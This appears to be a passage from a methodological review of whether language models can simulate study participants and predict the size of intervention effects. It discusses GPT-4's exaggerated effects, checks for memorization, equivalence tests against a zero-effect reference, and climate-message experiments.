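| | Measured effect | Simulation that doubles effects | Simulation that adds 0.3 days | Simulation that misses by 0.1 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Message B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
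| Message C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Message D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with measured effects | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average error | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The two simulations with perfect correlations have the largest errors. Correlation measures only how closely the points follow a rising straight line, so it doesn't change if you multiply every prediction by the same positive number or add the same amount to each.

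The insurer needs only the right ranking to pick the best message for a human trial, and all three simulations rank D first. But to avoid doing harm, it needs the right sign for each message's effect. The simulation that adds 0.3 days would lead it to send message A, which makes people exercise less.

The insurer needs to know the size of each message's effect to decide whether the message is worth its cost. If a message pays for itself only when it adds at least 0.3 days, the insurer should send only D. Relying on the simulation that doubles effects would lead it to send C as well.

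Planning the human trial also requires knowing the size of the effect, because the number of participants needed is proportional to 1 / effect². If the insurer plans for an effect twice as large as the real one, it recruits a quarter of the people it needs. A trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have about a 29% chance.

A ranking is also enough for some harmful uses. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most effective ones from a list.

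A prediction of twice the true effect is as far off as a prediction of no effect. When the true effect is 0.4 days, predictions of 0.8 and 0 both miss by 0.4. Accordingly, in the reanalysis of the 156 comparisons, GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting no effect. Multiplying the predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments made it 66% lower.

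These two percentages also give a rough check on Bickley's factor of two. If λ is the best factor to multiply the predictions by, then

reduction before rescaling = reduction after rescaling × (2λ − 1) / λ²

The score was 0.10 before rescaling and 0.66 after, which implies a λ of about 0.52, so the predictions were nearly twice as large as they should have been. At λ = 0.5, the unscaled predictions would have been no better than predicting zero for every effect, however well they ranked the effects.

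It is less clear why GPT-4 exaggerated the effects. One possible cause is focalism, which Gui and Toubia suspected in their grocery simulation. GPT-4 may give the intervention too much weight because it is often the most prominent thing in the prompt. Human participants may also skim the text or forget it by the time they reach the question, which would make its measured effect smaller.

### Could the model have read the results?

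A language model's training text includes journal articles and news reports about experiments. If GPT-4's training text reported that one message raised support for a policy and another didn't, the model could have produced simulated answers to match without predicting anyone's reaction. Such *memorization* would make a simulation look more accurate on published experiments than on new interventions, which have no results to memorize.

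Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had memorized the results by looking at experiments that nobody had published or publicly posted by its *training cutoff*, the date its training data end. Correlations remained high for these experiments. In the 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies in an earlier version of the archive. Memorized results therefore can't explain most of GPT-4's success.

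Some doubt remains because researchers may overlook a conference talk or an early draft that reported the results. Even when the results were new, GPT-4's training data could have included similar experiments. Predicting from similar experiments is legitimate, and human experts do it too, but it may work less well for an intervention unlike anything in the literature. Now that the archive has been released, it is also less useful for testing newer models, whose training data may include all 70 sets of results.

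Asking a model what it remembers gives only a partial answer. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized the experiment with the climate message in all 20 attempts but, when given no persona, failed a test of whether it could reproduce the published share of people who support action. That share is part of the message, not its effect, and a model might be influenced by a result it cannot recite.

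Memorization is hardest to rule out when a single prediction is very accurate. Batistoni and colleagues say their most striking successes in the two vaccination trials were that GPT-4o matched the published Swedish estimate and Qwen3 32B agreed fully with the Ghanaian results. These are also the two cases in which they cannot rule out that the models had seen the published papers.

### Field experiments

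Survey experiments measure what people say right after reading something. In field experiments, researchers change something in people's ordinary lives and record what they do, often months later. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether GPT models could forecast the results of 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, on topics including job discrimination, incentives for students and household finance.

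Chen and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to extract a description of each experiment and its conclusions, 1,261 in all. For each conclusion, Claude wrote two false alternatives. If the paper found that housing vouchers reduce employment, one alternative was that they increase it and the other was that there is no relationship. The GPT model then read the description and chose one of the three statements. Chen and colleagues repeated each question several times and counted a choice as correct if it matched the paper's conclusion.

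The choices were correct 78% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. That baseline is too low, because someone who assumes that most published conclusions report an effect could ignore the "no relationship" option and be right up to half of the time by guessing between the other two.

A correct choice also doesn't show that a model can predict the size of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income". A model could therefore score 100% and still be no help to a government that needs to know whether job training pays for itself.

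Accuracy averaged 78%, but the model was right nearly every time for 71% of the conclusions and almost never for 18%. Because it repeats the same mistake, asking again doesn't help much, and a user can't take a consistent answer as a sign of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found many of the failures in experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This may be because language models learn from what people write, which differs from how they behave in such situations. Training models to be polite and neutral could also contribute. The failures on social norms matter because telling people what most others do or think is a popular intervention.

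This test is less protected against memorization than the one on unpublished survey experiments. Chen and colleagues separately examined experiments published in 2024, but economics papers often circulate as drafts for years before publication. The descriptions also came from finished papers, written by people who already knew the results. A manual check found no conclusions in the descriptions, but it might have missed subtler hints, such as an emphasis on whatever turned out to matter.

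Here the model made forecasts directly, without simulating participants. Batistoni and colleagues did simulate participants for their two trials of real vaccination behaviour. They conclude that the simulations don't provide the size of the effect, which is what a trial is run to find out.

### One experiment, three models

The choice of model can matter more than any other factor. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. In the treated arm, each headline came with an AI-generated label, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models then rated the same headlines in the role of each participant, and Hoq and Weninger analysed all the ratings the same way.

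| | Variation in ratings explained by seeing labels | Extra trust in headlines from one's own political side | Correlation with human rating changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 points | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | about 0 | 0.72 |

Seeing labels raised the average rating among people and in all three simulations, so a test of direction alone would pass every model. But the labels explained 56 times as much of the variation in Llama's ratings as in people's. (The share for people is small partly because the labels push ratings up for some headlines and down for others.)

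The last column compares how much the ratings changed for each combination of headline, political affiliation and label. Gemma and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same correlation, but Gemma's changes were smaller than the human ones, while GPT-5.2's were about the right size. Simulated experiments therefore don't always overestimate effects, and a researcher can't assume that halving every simulated effect will make it accurate.

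GPT-5.2 was also by far the strongest of the three models. The other two are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so their failures are weak evidence of how well current models perform. The evidence for GPT-5.2's success comes from only one well-studied kind of experiment.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models still make large errors when they simulate study participants. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a model for predicting human behaviour, and compares it with general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model simulated 4,277 participants in 45 conditions from 15 studies. The effects simulated by the general-purpose models correlated with those measured in humans at only 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.87 for Chiron.

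The comparison uses Cohen's *d*, a standardized effect size. The general-purpose models' estimates differed from the human values by 0.80 to 3.90 on average, compared with 0.22 for Chiron. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is a large effect.

Much of this error comes from the lost variation described in the previous section, which inflates standardized effects. In one study, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each had a pair of conditions with no variation. GPT-4's overestimates in the reanalysis of the 70 survey experiments must have another cause, because the researchers divided both the simulated and the human effects by the human standard deviation. Anyone who simulates an experiment can avoid the inflation from lost variation by doing the same, or by reporting effects in their original units.

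Exaggerating effects can improve a model's score. The general-purpose models were better than Chiron at predicting which effects would be statistically significant, scoring 0.74 to 0.79 out of 1 compared with 0.68. This is probably because inflated effects easily pass the threshold for significance, which raises the score when most of the human effects are significant too.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead underestimated effects in the experiments with climate messages. The preregistered tests found no overestimation, and the results for average effects ruled out overestimates of more than 0.08 standard deviations. Reading the messages changed simulated participants' beliefs about what other people think by only 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people. The researchers chose to emphasize this outcome after seeing the results, so its error may be unusually large. Still, halving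 the simulated effect, a correction based on GPT-4's record, would have made the prediction worse.

The most encouraging results for recent models come from direct forecasts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave six models economists' registered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The studies' results first became public after the models' training cutoffs. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them on randomized experiments. The table covers the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, the only ones recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra. Errors are in squared standard deviations.

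| Prediction | Mean squared error | Reduction from zero reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reference | 0.0400 | |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% |

All six models beat both baselines without any rescaling. The models differ only slightly from each other, except for GPT-5.1. The averages give each paper equal weight. If each question counts equally instead, GPT-6 Astra's reduction is 36%.

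Part of the remaining error is noise in the human results. If an experiment measures an effect with standard error SE, even a perfect forecast of the true effect has an expected squared error of SE². Vivalt subtracted this amount for the 538 questions with a known standard error. This reduced GPT-6 Astra's squared error to 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for the zero reference. Taking square roots, the typical forecast missed by 0.12 standard deviations, when the typical effect was about 0.20. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a large effect from a negligible one, but they are often too imprecise to show whether a programme is worth its cost.

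The forecasts were only slightly exaggerated. Vivalt fitted a line through the forecasts and the results, where a slope of 1 would mean that results rise one-for-one with forecasts. The slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra, much closer to 1 than the 0.52 implied by GPT-4's predictions for the survey experiments. But the two studies used different experiments, models and methods, so it's unclear whether newer models, direct forecasting or something else explains the difference.

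The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The confidence interval from a simulated experiment doesn't show how far off the estimate is likely to be, because it doesn't account for bias.

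To guard against memorization, Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each result and asked the models for any results they recalled. The models reported none for the papers in the sample, though they did for some papers Vivalt had already excluded. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and each model's forecasts were still more accurate than the average of the other papers' effects. If leaked results explained the accuracy, removing those papers should have eliminated this advantage.

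The selection of questions is a more serious limitation. Vivalt's procedure extracted 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but most had no clear counterpart in the published papers, and only about a tenth remained after all the checks. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans. The models tended to do better with longer plans, so an insurer with a two-line description of a new message should expect larger errors.

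## What a match with a human experiment establishes

Researchers who use the validate-then-simulate approach that Hullman and colleagues describe need a rule for deciding when a simulated effect matches a measured one. Under a standard statistical rule, a simulation in which the intervention has no effect can count as a match.

### Testing whether two effects are close enough

The lack of a significant difference between the simulated and measured effects is weak grounds for accepting a simulation. Noisy data rarely show significant differences, so a simulation would be most likely to pass this test when the human experiment was poor.

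Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of researchers who tire people by having them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this doesn't affect their mood. With 15 people per group, the tired group's average mood is 0.32 points lower. The difference isn't significant (P = 0.42), but its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so carrying the boxes may have lowered people's mood by almost a point.

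An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, δ, the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out a true difference below −δ and one above +δ. Both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. With a margin of half a point, the study of 30 people fails the equivalence test. If 200 people per group had produced the same averages, the interval would run from −0.498 to −0.142 and the study would just pass. The difference would also be significantly different from zero, so two averages can be close enough to pass without being equal.

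To test a simulation, researchers apply the same procedure to its error, E, which is the simulated effect minus the measured one. The simulation passes if

|E| + 1.645 × SE_E < δ

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error of the difference, SE_E, includes the noise in both estimated effects. If the two estimates are independent, SE_E is √(SE_S² + SE_H²), where S stands for the simulation and H for the human experiment.

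*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends this test, typically with a margin of 0.05 for standardized effects, and treats a model that passes as a validated measuring instrument for that application.

### When a prediction of no effect passes too

In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) ask how the zero reference would do on the same test. It predicts an effect of exactly zero, so its error is as large as the measured effect, b, and its only noise is that of the human experiment. It passes if

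|b| + 1.645 × SE_H < δ

They call the left-hand side the *zero-reference threshold*. One of the experiments they examine measured an effect of 0.007 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.028, which gives

0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053

A prediction that the intervention has no effect would pass with any margin above 0.053. A researcher can calculate this threshold from the published human results before running any simulations.

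The second term alone is the *precision floor*, here 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.046. It is the smallest margin that an independent simulation could meet, even if it reproduced the measured effect exactly. Simulating more people doesn't lower the floor, because the noise comes from the human experiment.

A simulation can pass where the zero reference fails, which Shao and colleagues call *separation*, only if the margin lies between the floor and the threshold. The range between those two values is as wide as the measured effect. In the example, it runs from 0.046 to 0.053, so the experiment can hardly distinguish a good simulation from one that ignores the intervention.

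For an experiment with two equal arms, the floor is below δ only if each arm has more than about 2 × (1.645 / δ)² participants. That is 136 per arm for a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, about 540 for 0.10, and about 2,165 for 0.05. Few experiments reach the last of these sizes.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they try to show that a new drug works as well as an old one, because finding no difference means little if the trial couldn't have detected one. The US Food and Drug Administration calls a trial's ability to detect a difference *assay sensitivity*.

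Separation can also happen by luck. Suppose the measured effect is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.05, and the margin is 0.20. The zero reference narrowly fails, since its threshold is just above 0.20. If a simulation in which the intervention has no effect is precise enough that SE_E is 0.051, a tiny chance effect in the right direction is enough for it to pass. Shao and colleagues calculate that this would happen 43% of the time. To keep the risk at 5% or less, the margin must be no larger than

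|b| + 1.645 × (SE_E − SE_S)

which is 0.185 in this case.

### GPT-4's passes in the survey experiments

Shao and colleagues applied the test, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, to GPT-4's predictions for the 156 comparisons from the 70 survey experiments.

| | Zero reference passes | Zero reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
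| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

GPT-4 matched the human effect in 58 comparisons, but always predicting zero would have matched it in 72. A model with the same noise as GPT-4 but no response to the interventions would match it in 61.4 on average. The number of matches therefore provides no evidence that GPT-4 can predict how people respond.

The 16 comparisons in which only GPT-4 passed do provide such evidence. The unresponsive model would be expected to achieve only 1.58 of these, and the difference of 14.4 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.9 to 24.0. GPT-4's high correlation with the measured effects also stands, because a prediction that is always zero can't rank interventions. The reanalysis shows that the optimistic reading was wrong to treat frequent agreement with human results as proof that a simulation works. GPT-4 can still tell larger effects from smaller ones, but it has a poor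 record of predicting their size.

GPT-4's overlap with the zero reference does not by itself show that its predictions are poor, because many of the measured effects are small. Even a model that reproduced every measured effect, apart from noise like GPT-4's, would share about half of its passes with the zero reference, compared with 72% for GPT-4. Rescaling GPT-4's exaggerated predictions raised its passes from 58 to 76, of which 22 were separations.

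Counting how often a simulation and an experiment agree on statistical significance has the same weakness. The human effect wasn't significant in 93 of the 156 comparisons, so always predicting "not significant" would be right in 93 cases (60%). GPT-4 was right in 91 (58%) or 110 (71%), depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated its standard errors.

Shao and colleagues added this exploratory reanalysis after seeing the results of their own simulations, and they chose the margin of 0.20 with this archive in mind. A margin of 0.10 would have been little use, since no independent prediction could have passed in 63% of the comparisons. The main finding doesn't seem to depend on the margin, because GPT-4 shared more of its passes with the zero reference than the near-perfect model did at every margin from 0.15 to 0.30. Choosing a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions would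 have been much worse, because the unresponsive model would then be expected to separate at some margin in 48.9 comparisons, compared with 63 for GPT-4.

### Two messages about other people's views

For their main study, Shao and colleagues registered their hypotheses and margins before generating any results. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several open models to simulate two experiments on climate messages, with personas based on the real participants.

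In the first experiment, from *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), Americans guessed what share of the population thinks people should try to fight global warming. Their average guess was 17 percentage points too low. The treatment group then learned that the true share was 79%. In the second, from *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger and colleagues gave people in 11 countries the corresponding information about public opinion on climate change in their own country.

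Shao and colleagues compared the effects on people's intentions to speak out about or discuss climate change. They also compared the *gradients*, which measure how much the effect changes with a person's earlier guess. A negative gradient means the message works better on people who guessed too low. The margin was 0.10 standard deviations throughout.

| Intentions | People | Sonnet 5.5 | Zero-reference threshold | Does Sonnet 5.5 pass? |
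|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average effect | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.053 | Yes |
| United States, gradient | −0.016 | −0.002 | 0.061 | Yes |
| 11 countries, average effect | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.080 | Yes |
| 11 countries, gradient | 0.036 | −0.032 | 0.085 | No |

Sonnet 5.5 passed three of the four tests. The zero reference passed all four, because every threshold is below 0.10. Two of the open models, Qwen and Gemma, also passed the test of the American average effect, although they predicted that the message would slightly reduce people's intentions.

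The human results were public when Shao and colleagues registered the study, so they could have calculated the thresholds in advance. They added this check only after seeing Sonnet's results. The timing doesn't affect the arithmetic, because the margin and the human estimates were already fixed.

People barely responded on these outcomes. Andre and colleagues chose a different main outcome, how much of 450 dollars participants would give to a climate charity, and the message raised it by 16 dollars. They found no significant effect on willingness to engage in political activism. Geiger and colleagues called their message "largely ineffective", apart from a slight rise in willingness to express an opinion. The match on intentions helps to check whether the model predicts large effects where people show none, but it can't show that the model would predict an effect that exists.

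### Agreement, direction and size

A test of whether a simulation responds to an intervention must be one that an unresponsive model would fail. Shao and colleagues call such a test a *response control* and registered one in advance. They predicted a negative gradient for beliefs about other people's views, because people who had most underestimated support for climate action should raise their estimates the most after reading the message.

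Sonnet 5.5 passed in both experiments. Its gradients were −0.162 in the United States and −0.096 in the 11 countries, compared with −0.182 and −0.081 for people. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral also passed in the American experiment. Their gradients had the right sign but, at −0.032 to −0.045, were less than a quarter the size of the human one.

In the American experiment, Sonnet's average change in beliefs was also much too small, at 0.065 standard deviations compared with 0.351 for people. These beliefs were estimates of how many other people support six climate-friendly actions, such as eating less meat. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.337 to −0.237, far outside the margin of 0.10. Shao and colleagues had registered this outcome only as descriptive and singled it out later, but the other four models that answered these questions also showed a smaller change than people did.

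Sonnet could nearly match the human gradient and still miss the average change because the two measure different things. A rough calculation from the published figures separates them. The average guess was 17 points too low, and guesses had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the average person was about 0.8 standard deviations below the truth. Multiplying 0.8 by the human gradient accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.351 average change. The remaining 0.21 is the change to expect in someone who had guessed correctly. For Sonnet, the same calculation leaves about −0.06. Sonnet reproduced the message's additional effect on people who had guessed wrong, but not the general rise in people's estimates.

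Sonnet therefore matched the human result on intentions without reproducing the change in beliefs. The message changed people's beliefs considerably and their intentions hardly at all, whereas in the simulation it changed both only slightly. Despite passing this test, Sonnet might underestimate the effect of another message that changes people's behaviour by changing their beliefs.

A simulation can also match people on average while getting individuals wrong. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after reading comments from Reddit. They gave six models each person's initial view and asked them to predict the later one. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average error, 0.01 points on a five-point scale, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled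 out. Its answers for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result.

Pohl and colleagues found no significant average difference between people and five of the six models, but this wasn't an equivalence test, so it doesn't establish that the averages match. The models also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that models shown other people's opinions were more easily influenced than humans. Here too, the errors in response size go in both directions.

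### A facilitator for group discussions

Shao and colleagues' second study simulated groups instead of individuals. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had groups of five people choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each person received roughly half of the 30 facts about the cities. Each person's facts favoured Myloria, but the full set favoured Eldoron, so a group could find the best choice only by sharing what its members knew.

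In one arm, 70 groups discussed the choice for ten minutes on their own. In another, GPT-4o joined 70 groups as a facilitator. It posted a message about every 90 seconds, often asking a quiet member to contribute. Facilitated groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average, though they were no better at choosing the city. With a standard error of 0.81 facts, the precision floor is

1.645 × 0.81 = 1.33 facts

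and the zero-reference threshold is 2.9 + 1.33 = 4.23 facts. Even with 140 groups of real people, the experiment can't confirm that a simulation is accurate to within one fact.

In the simulation, one model played all five members and GPT-4o again played the facilitator.

| | Effect of the facilitator | Error | Smallest margin it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +2.9 facts | | |
| Qwen | +1.39 facts | −1.51 | 3.07 |
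| Sonnet 5.5 | +1.02 facts | −1.88 | 3.28 |
| Mistral | −1.79 facts | −4.69 | 6.19 |

Sonnet and Qwen got the direction of the effect right. With a margin of, say, 3.5 facts, they would pass an equivalence test that the zero reference would fail. But that margin is larger than the whole human effect, so passing would be almost no evidence that they got the size right. No margin can separate Mistral from the zero reference, because Mistral needs a margin above 4.23 facts to pass, and the zero reference also passes at those margins.

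Sonnet could not have matched the human effect whatever the facilitator did, because its groups mentioned an average of 27.24 of the 30 facts without help, which left room for an increase of at most 2.76. Real groups leave facts out because some members say little, and the facilitator is meant to correct this. Sonnet's simulated members shared nearly everything, so there was little to correct. The ceiling doesn't fully explain the shortfall, though, since Sonnet's increase was 1.02, only 37% of what was possible. The last few facts may have been the hardest to bring out.

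GPT-4o also counted the facts, which could introduce another error. A research assistant who didn't know the model or arm recounted them in 15 simulated groups. The assistant's average count differed from GPT-4o's by only 0.07 facts, and the two found exactly the same facts in 12 groups. But in the five Mistral groups, the assistant counted an average of 0.67 fewer facts than GPT-4o without the facilitator and 0.50 more with it, so using the assistant's counts would raise the estimated effect in these groups by 1.17 facts. Like level bias, a counting error cancels only if it is the same in both arms. Five groups are too few to estimate this error well, since it comes from three discrepancies of one fact each.

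GPT-4o had already failed a planned check on its counting. In a pilot, its counts exactly matched another language model's on 61.7% of messages, below the 85% the plan required. The plan specified what to do in that case, and the researchers kept GPT-4o's counts. Using any of four alternative sets of labels instead changed the estimated effects by at most 0.23 facts.

Shao and colleagues registered the whole group study as exploratory and set no margin for it. After seeing the results, they calculated the margins at which each model separates and planned the human recount, though they made that plan before the recount began.

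### Five steps for checking a simulated effect

Shao and colleagues turn these checks into a protocol. The steps below use an invented example in which a health insurer has tested a message on real members and wants to know whether a model can simulate the message's effect on weekly exercise.

1. **Decide what the simulation is for.** Name the model, the prompt, the outcome and the quantity that matters, such as the average effect or the difference between groups. Choose the largest error that the decision can tolerate, in the same units, before looking at any simulated results. The insurer chooses δ = 0.20 days.

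2. **Check what the human experiment can show.** Calculate the zero-reference threshold and, if the simulation is independent of the human sample, the precision floor. The insurer's trial measured an effect of 0.40 days with a standard error of 0.08, so the floor is 0.13 days and the threshold is 0.53.
   - If δ is at or below the floor, no independent simulation can pass. Find a more precise experiment or pool several similar ones.
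   - If δ is between the floor and the threshold, as it is here, a pass can separate the simulation from the zero reference. Use the formula given earlier to check that luck alone would rarely produce this result.
   - If δ is above the threshold, a pass shows agreement within the margin but not that the model responds to the intervention.

3. **Run the simulation and test its error.** The insurer simulates an effect of 0.44 days with a standard error of 0.03. The error is 0.04 and its standard error is √(0.03² + 0.08²) = 0.085, so the result is 0.04 + 1.645 × 0.085 = 0.18. This is below 0.20, so the simulation passes where the zero reference fails. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the margin is well below the 5% limit of 0.49 days. If δ had been larger than the measured effect, the zero reference could have failed only because the trial was imprecise, and the insurer should also have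 checked that the simulated effect's own confidence interval excluded zero.

4. **Add the tests that the claim requires.** To claim that the model responds to the message, test the direction of its response on the outcome in question. To claim that it responds as strongly as people do, compare the sizes. Check that the simulated control arm leaves enough room for the effect: members who already exercise on 6.8 days a week can't add 0.40. If software scores the answers, have people rescore a sample from *each* arm and compare the errors between arms, not just the overall agreement.

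5. **Report everything.** Give the margin, the zero-reference threshold and the confidence interval for every planned outcome, including those that failed, and say which analyses came after the results. Repeat the check when the model changes, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

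## Why realistic responses do not guarantee a correct effect

The checks that Shao and colleagues recommend require a human experiment on the intervention, but people usually simulate an intervention because no such experiment exists. They often have answers from people who never received the intervention, and they can adjust the prompt until the simulated answers resemble these real ones. That resemblance does not guarantee that the simulated effect is correct.

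The shortcut relies on *statistical realism*, which is how closely simulated responses match the properties of observed human responses within each arm. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues, compared data from 15 models with seven real surveys on five types of statistical pattern. Surveys like these record what people think and how they live, so a model could reproduce them well without predicting how anyone responds to an intervention.

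Realism also has several aspects, which researchers may not be able to maximize together. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the demographic detail and the number of questions per prompt. He measured how well each version reproduced the participants' ranking, the distribution of their answers and the correlation between the scales. Versions that did well on one measure often did poorly on another.

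### Closer in both arms, further from the effect

Suppose the health insurer's message raises its members' exercise from 3.0 to 3.5 days a week, and two simulations give these invented averages.

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real members | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Simulation A | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Simulation B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Simulation B is more realistic in both arms, with an error of 0.2 days in each, compared with 0.8 for simulation A. But simulation A gets the effect exactly right, because its errors have the same size and sign and cancel. Simulation B's errors have opposite signs, so they add up to 0.4 days and make the estimated effect nearly twice the true one.

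If each arm's average is off by at most m, the effect is off by at most 2m. Realism in both arms is therefore reassuring when the effect is much larger than the errors, but a margin of 0.4 days allows the effect to be off by up to 0.8 days, which is more than an effect of 0.5. The insurer also can't check the treated arm until it has sent someone the message.

Checking individual answers is even less informative. If simulated members' answers are typically off by 2 days in either direction, and the errors follow a bell curve, making every treated answer 0.4 days too high raises the average error in that arm by only about 1%. Most of the error comes from differences between people that have little to do with the message.

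### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

In their study of climate messages, also circulated as *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji tested how closely realistic responses and accurate effects go together. They used an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or one of 11 interventions. One intervention told people that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the Earth. Another asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years.

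The experiment measured people's beliefs about climate change, their support for nine policies, and their action, measured as the number of trees (zero to eight) they earned through an online task. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

Li and Ji simulated each participant in the arm that person had been in, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The personas included age, education, possessions, political views and the person's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing warming. For comparison, they predicted the answers with linear regression and LASSO, a version of regression that shrinks weak predictors towards zero.

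In the table, the response error is the average gap between a person's real and predicted answers. The effect error is the average gap between the measured and predicted effects, calculated separately for each country and intervention.

| | Response error | Effect error | Effect error, beliefs | Effect error, policy support | Effect error, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 23.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
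| LASSO | 23.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |

The language models' response errors were close to those of the regressions, but their effect errors were about twice as large. Claude predicted individuals' actions less accurately than the other two models, but it had by far the smallest error in estimating the effects on action.

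Li and Ji then tried five ways of improving the prompt, testing each on 5,093 people from the control group. The most realistic version showed the model the answers of six similar people from the same country and arm, which lowered the response error from 23.8 to 22.9. In the full simulation, this prompt affected the effect error very differently across models, and it sometimes made the error for action much larger. Claude's rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. This happened even though the examples for the treated arms came from real people who had received the intervention, which someone testing a new message wouldn't have.

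A second prompt asked the model to work out the person's values, awareness of climate risks and sense of obligation before answering. Its response error in the control group was only slightly lower than the original prompt's (23.76 compared with 23.81), but it cut each model's average effect error by 34% to 41%. Claude's effect error fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points for beliefs and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support, but rose slightly for action, from 8.4 to 8.7. (Li and Ji's text attributes these figures to GPT, but their table lists the starting values under Claude.) A researcher who chose the prompt with the lowest response error would not have chosen the one that estimated the effects best.

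### Two more climate experiments

Li and Ji repeated the comparison of prompts on two other experiments. One tested six ways of preparing people in 12 countries to resist climate disinformation, and the other tested two ways of telling people in 27 countries about the scientific consensus.

| Prompt | Disinformation: response error | Disinformation: effect error | Consensus: response error | Consensus: effect error |
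|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.07 | 26.52 | 10.74 | 3.20 |
| Similar people's answers | 21.09 | 19.28 | 10.73 | 3.22 |
| Values first | 29.70 | 4.31 | 11.51 | 2.91 |

In both experiments, the prompt that produced the least realistic answers also gave the most accurate effect estimates, although in the consensus experiment the effect errors differed too little to favour any prompt. But in the disinformation experiment, showing the model similar people's answers improved both realism and effect accuracy compared with the original prompt.

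Language models had larger errors than the regressions on both measures in the disinformation experiment, but comparable errors in the consensus experiment.

### What the regressions knew

Li and Ji give two incompatible descriptions of the data used to fit the regressions. Their methods section describes a separate regression for each arm. If that description is correct, the regressions were fitted to answers from treated people, which the original prompt did not give the language models, so the regressions had an unfair advantage in the comparison.

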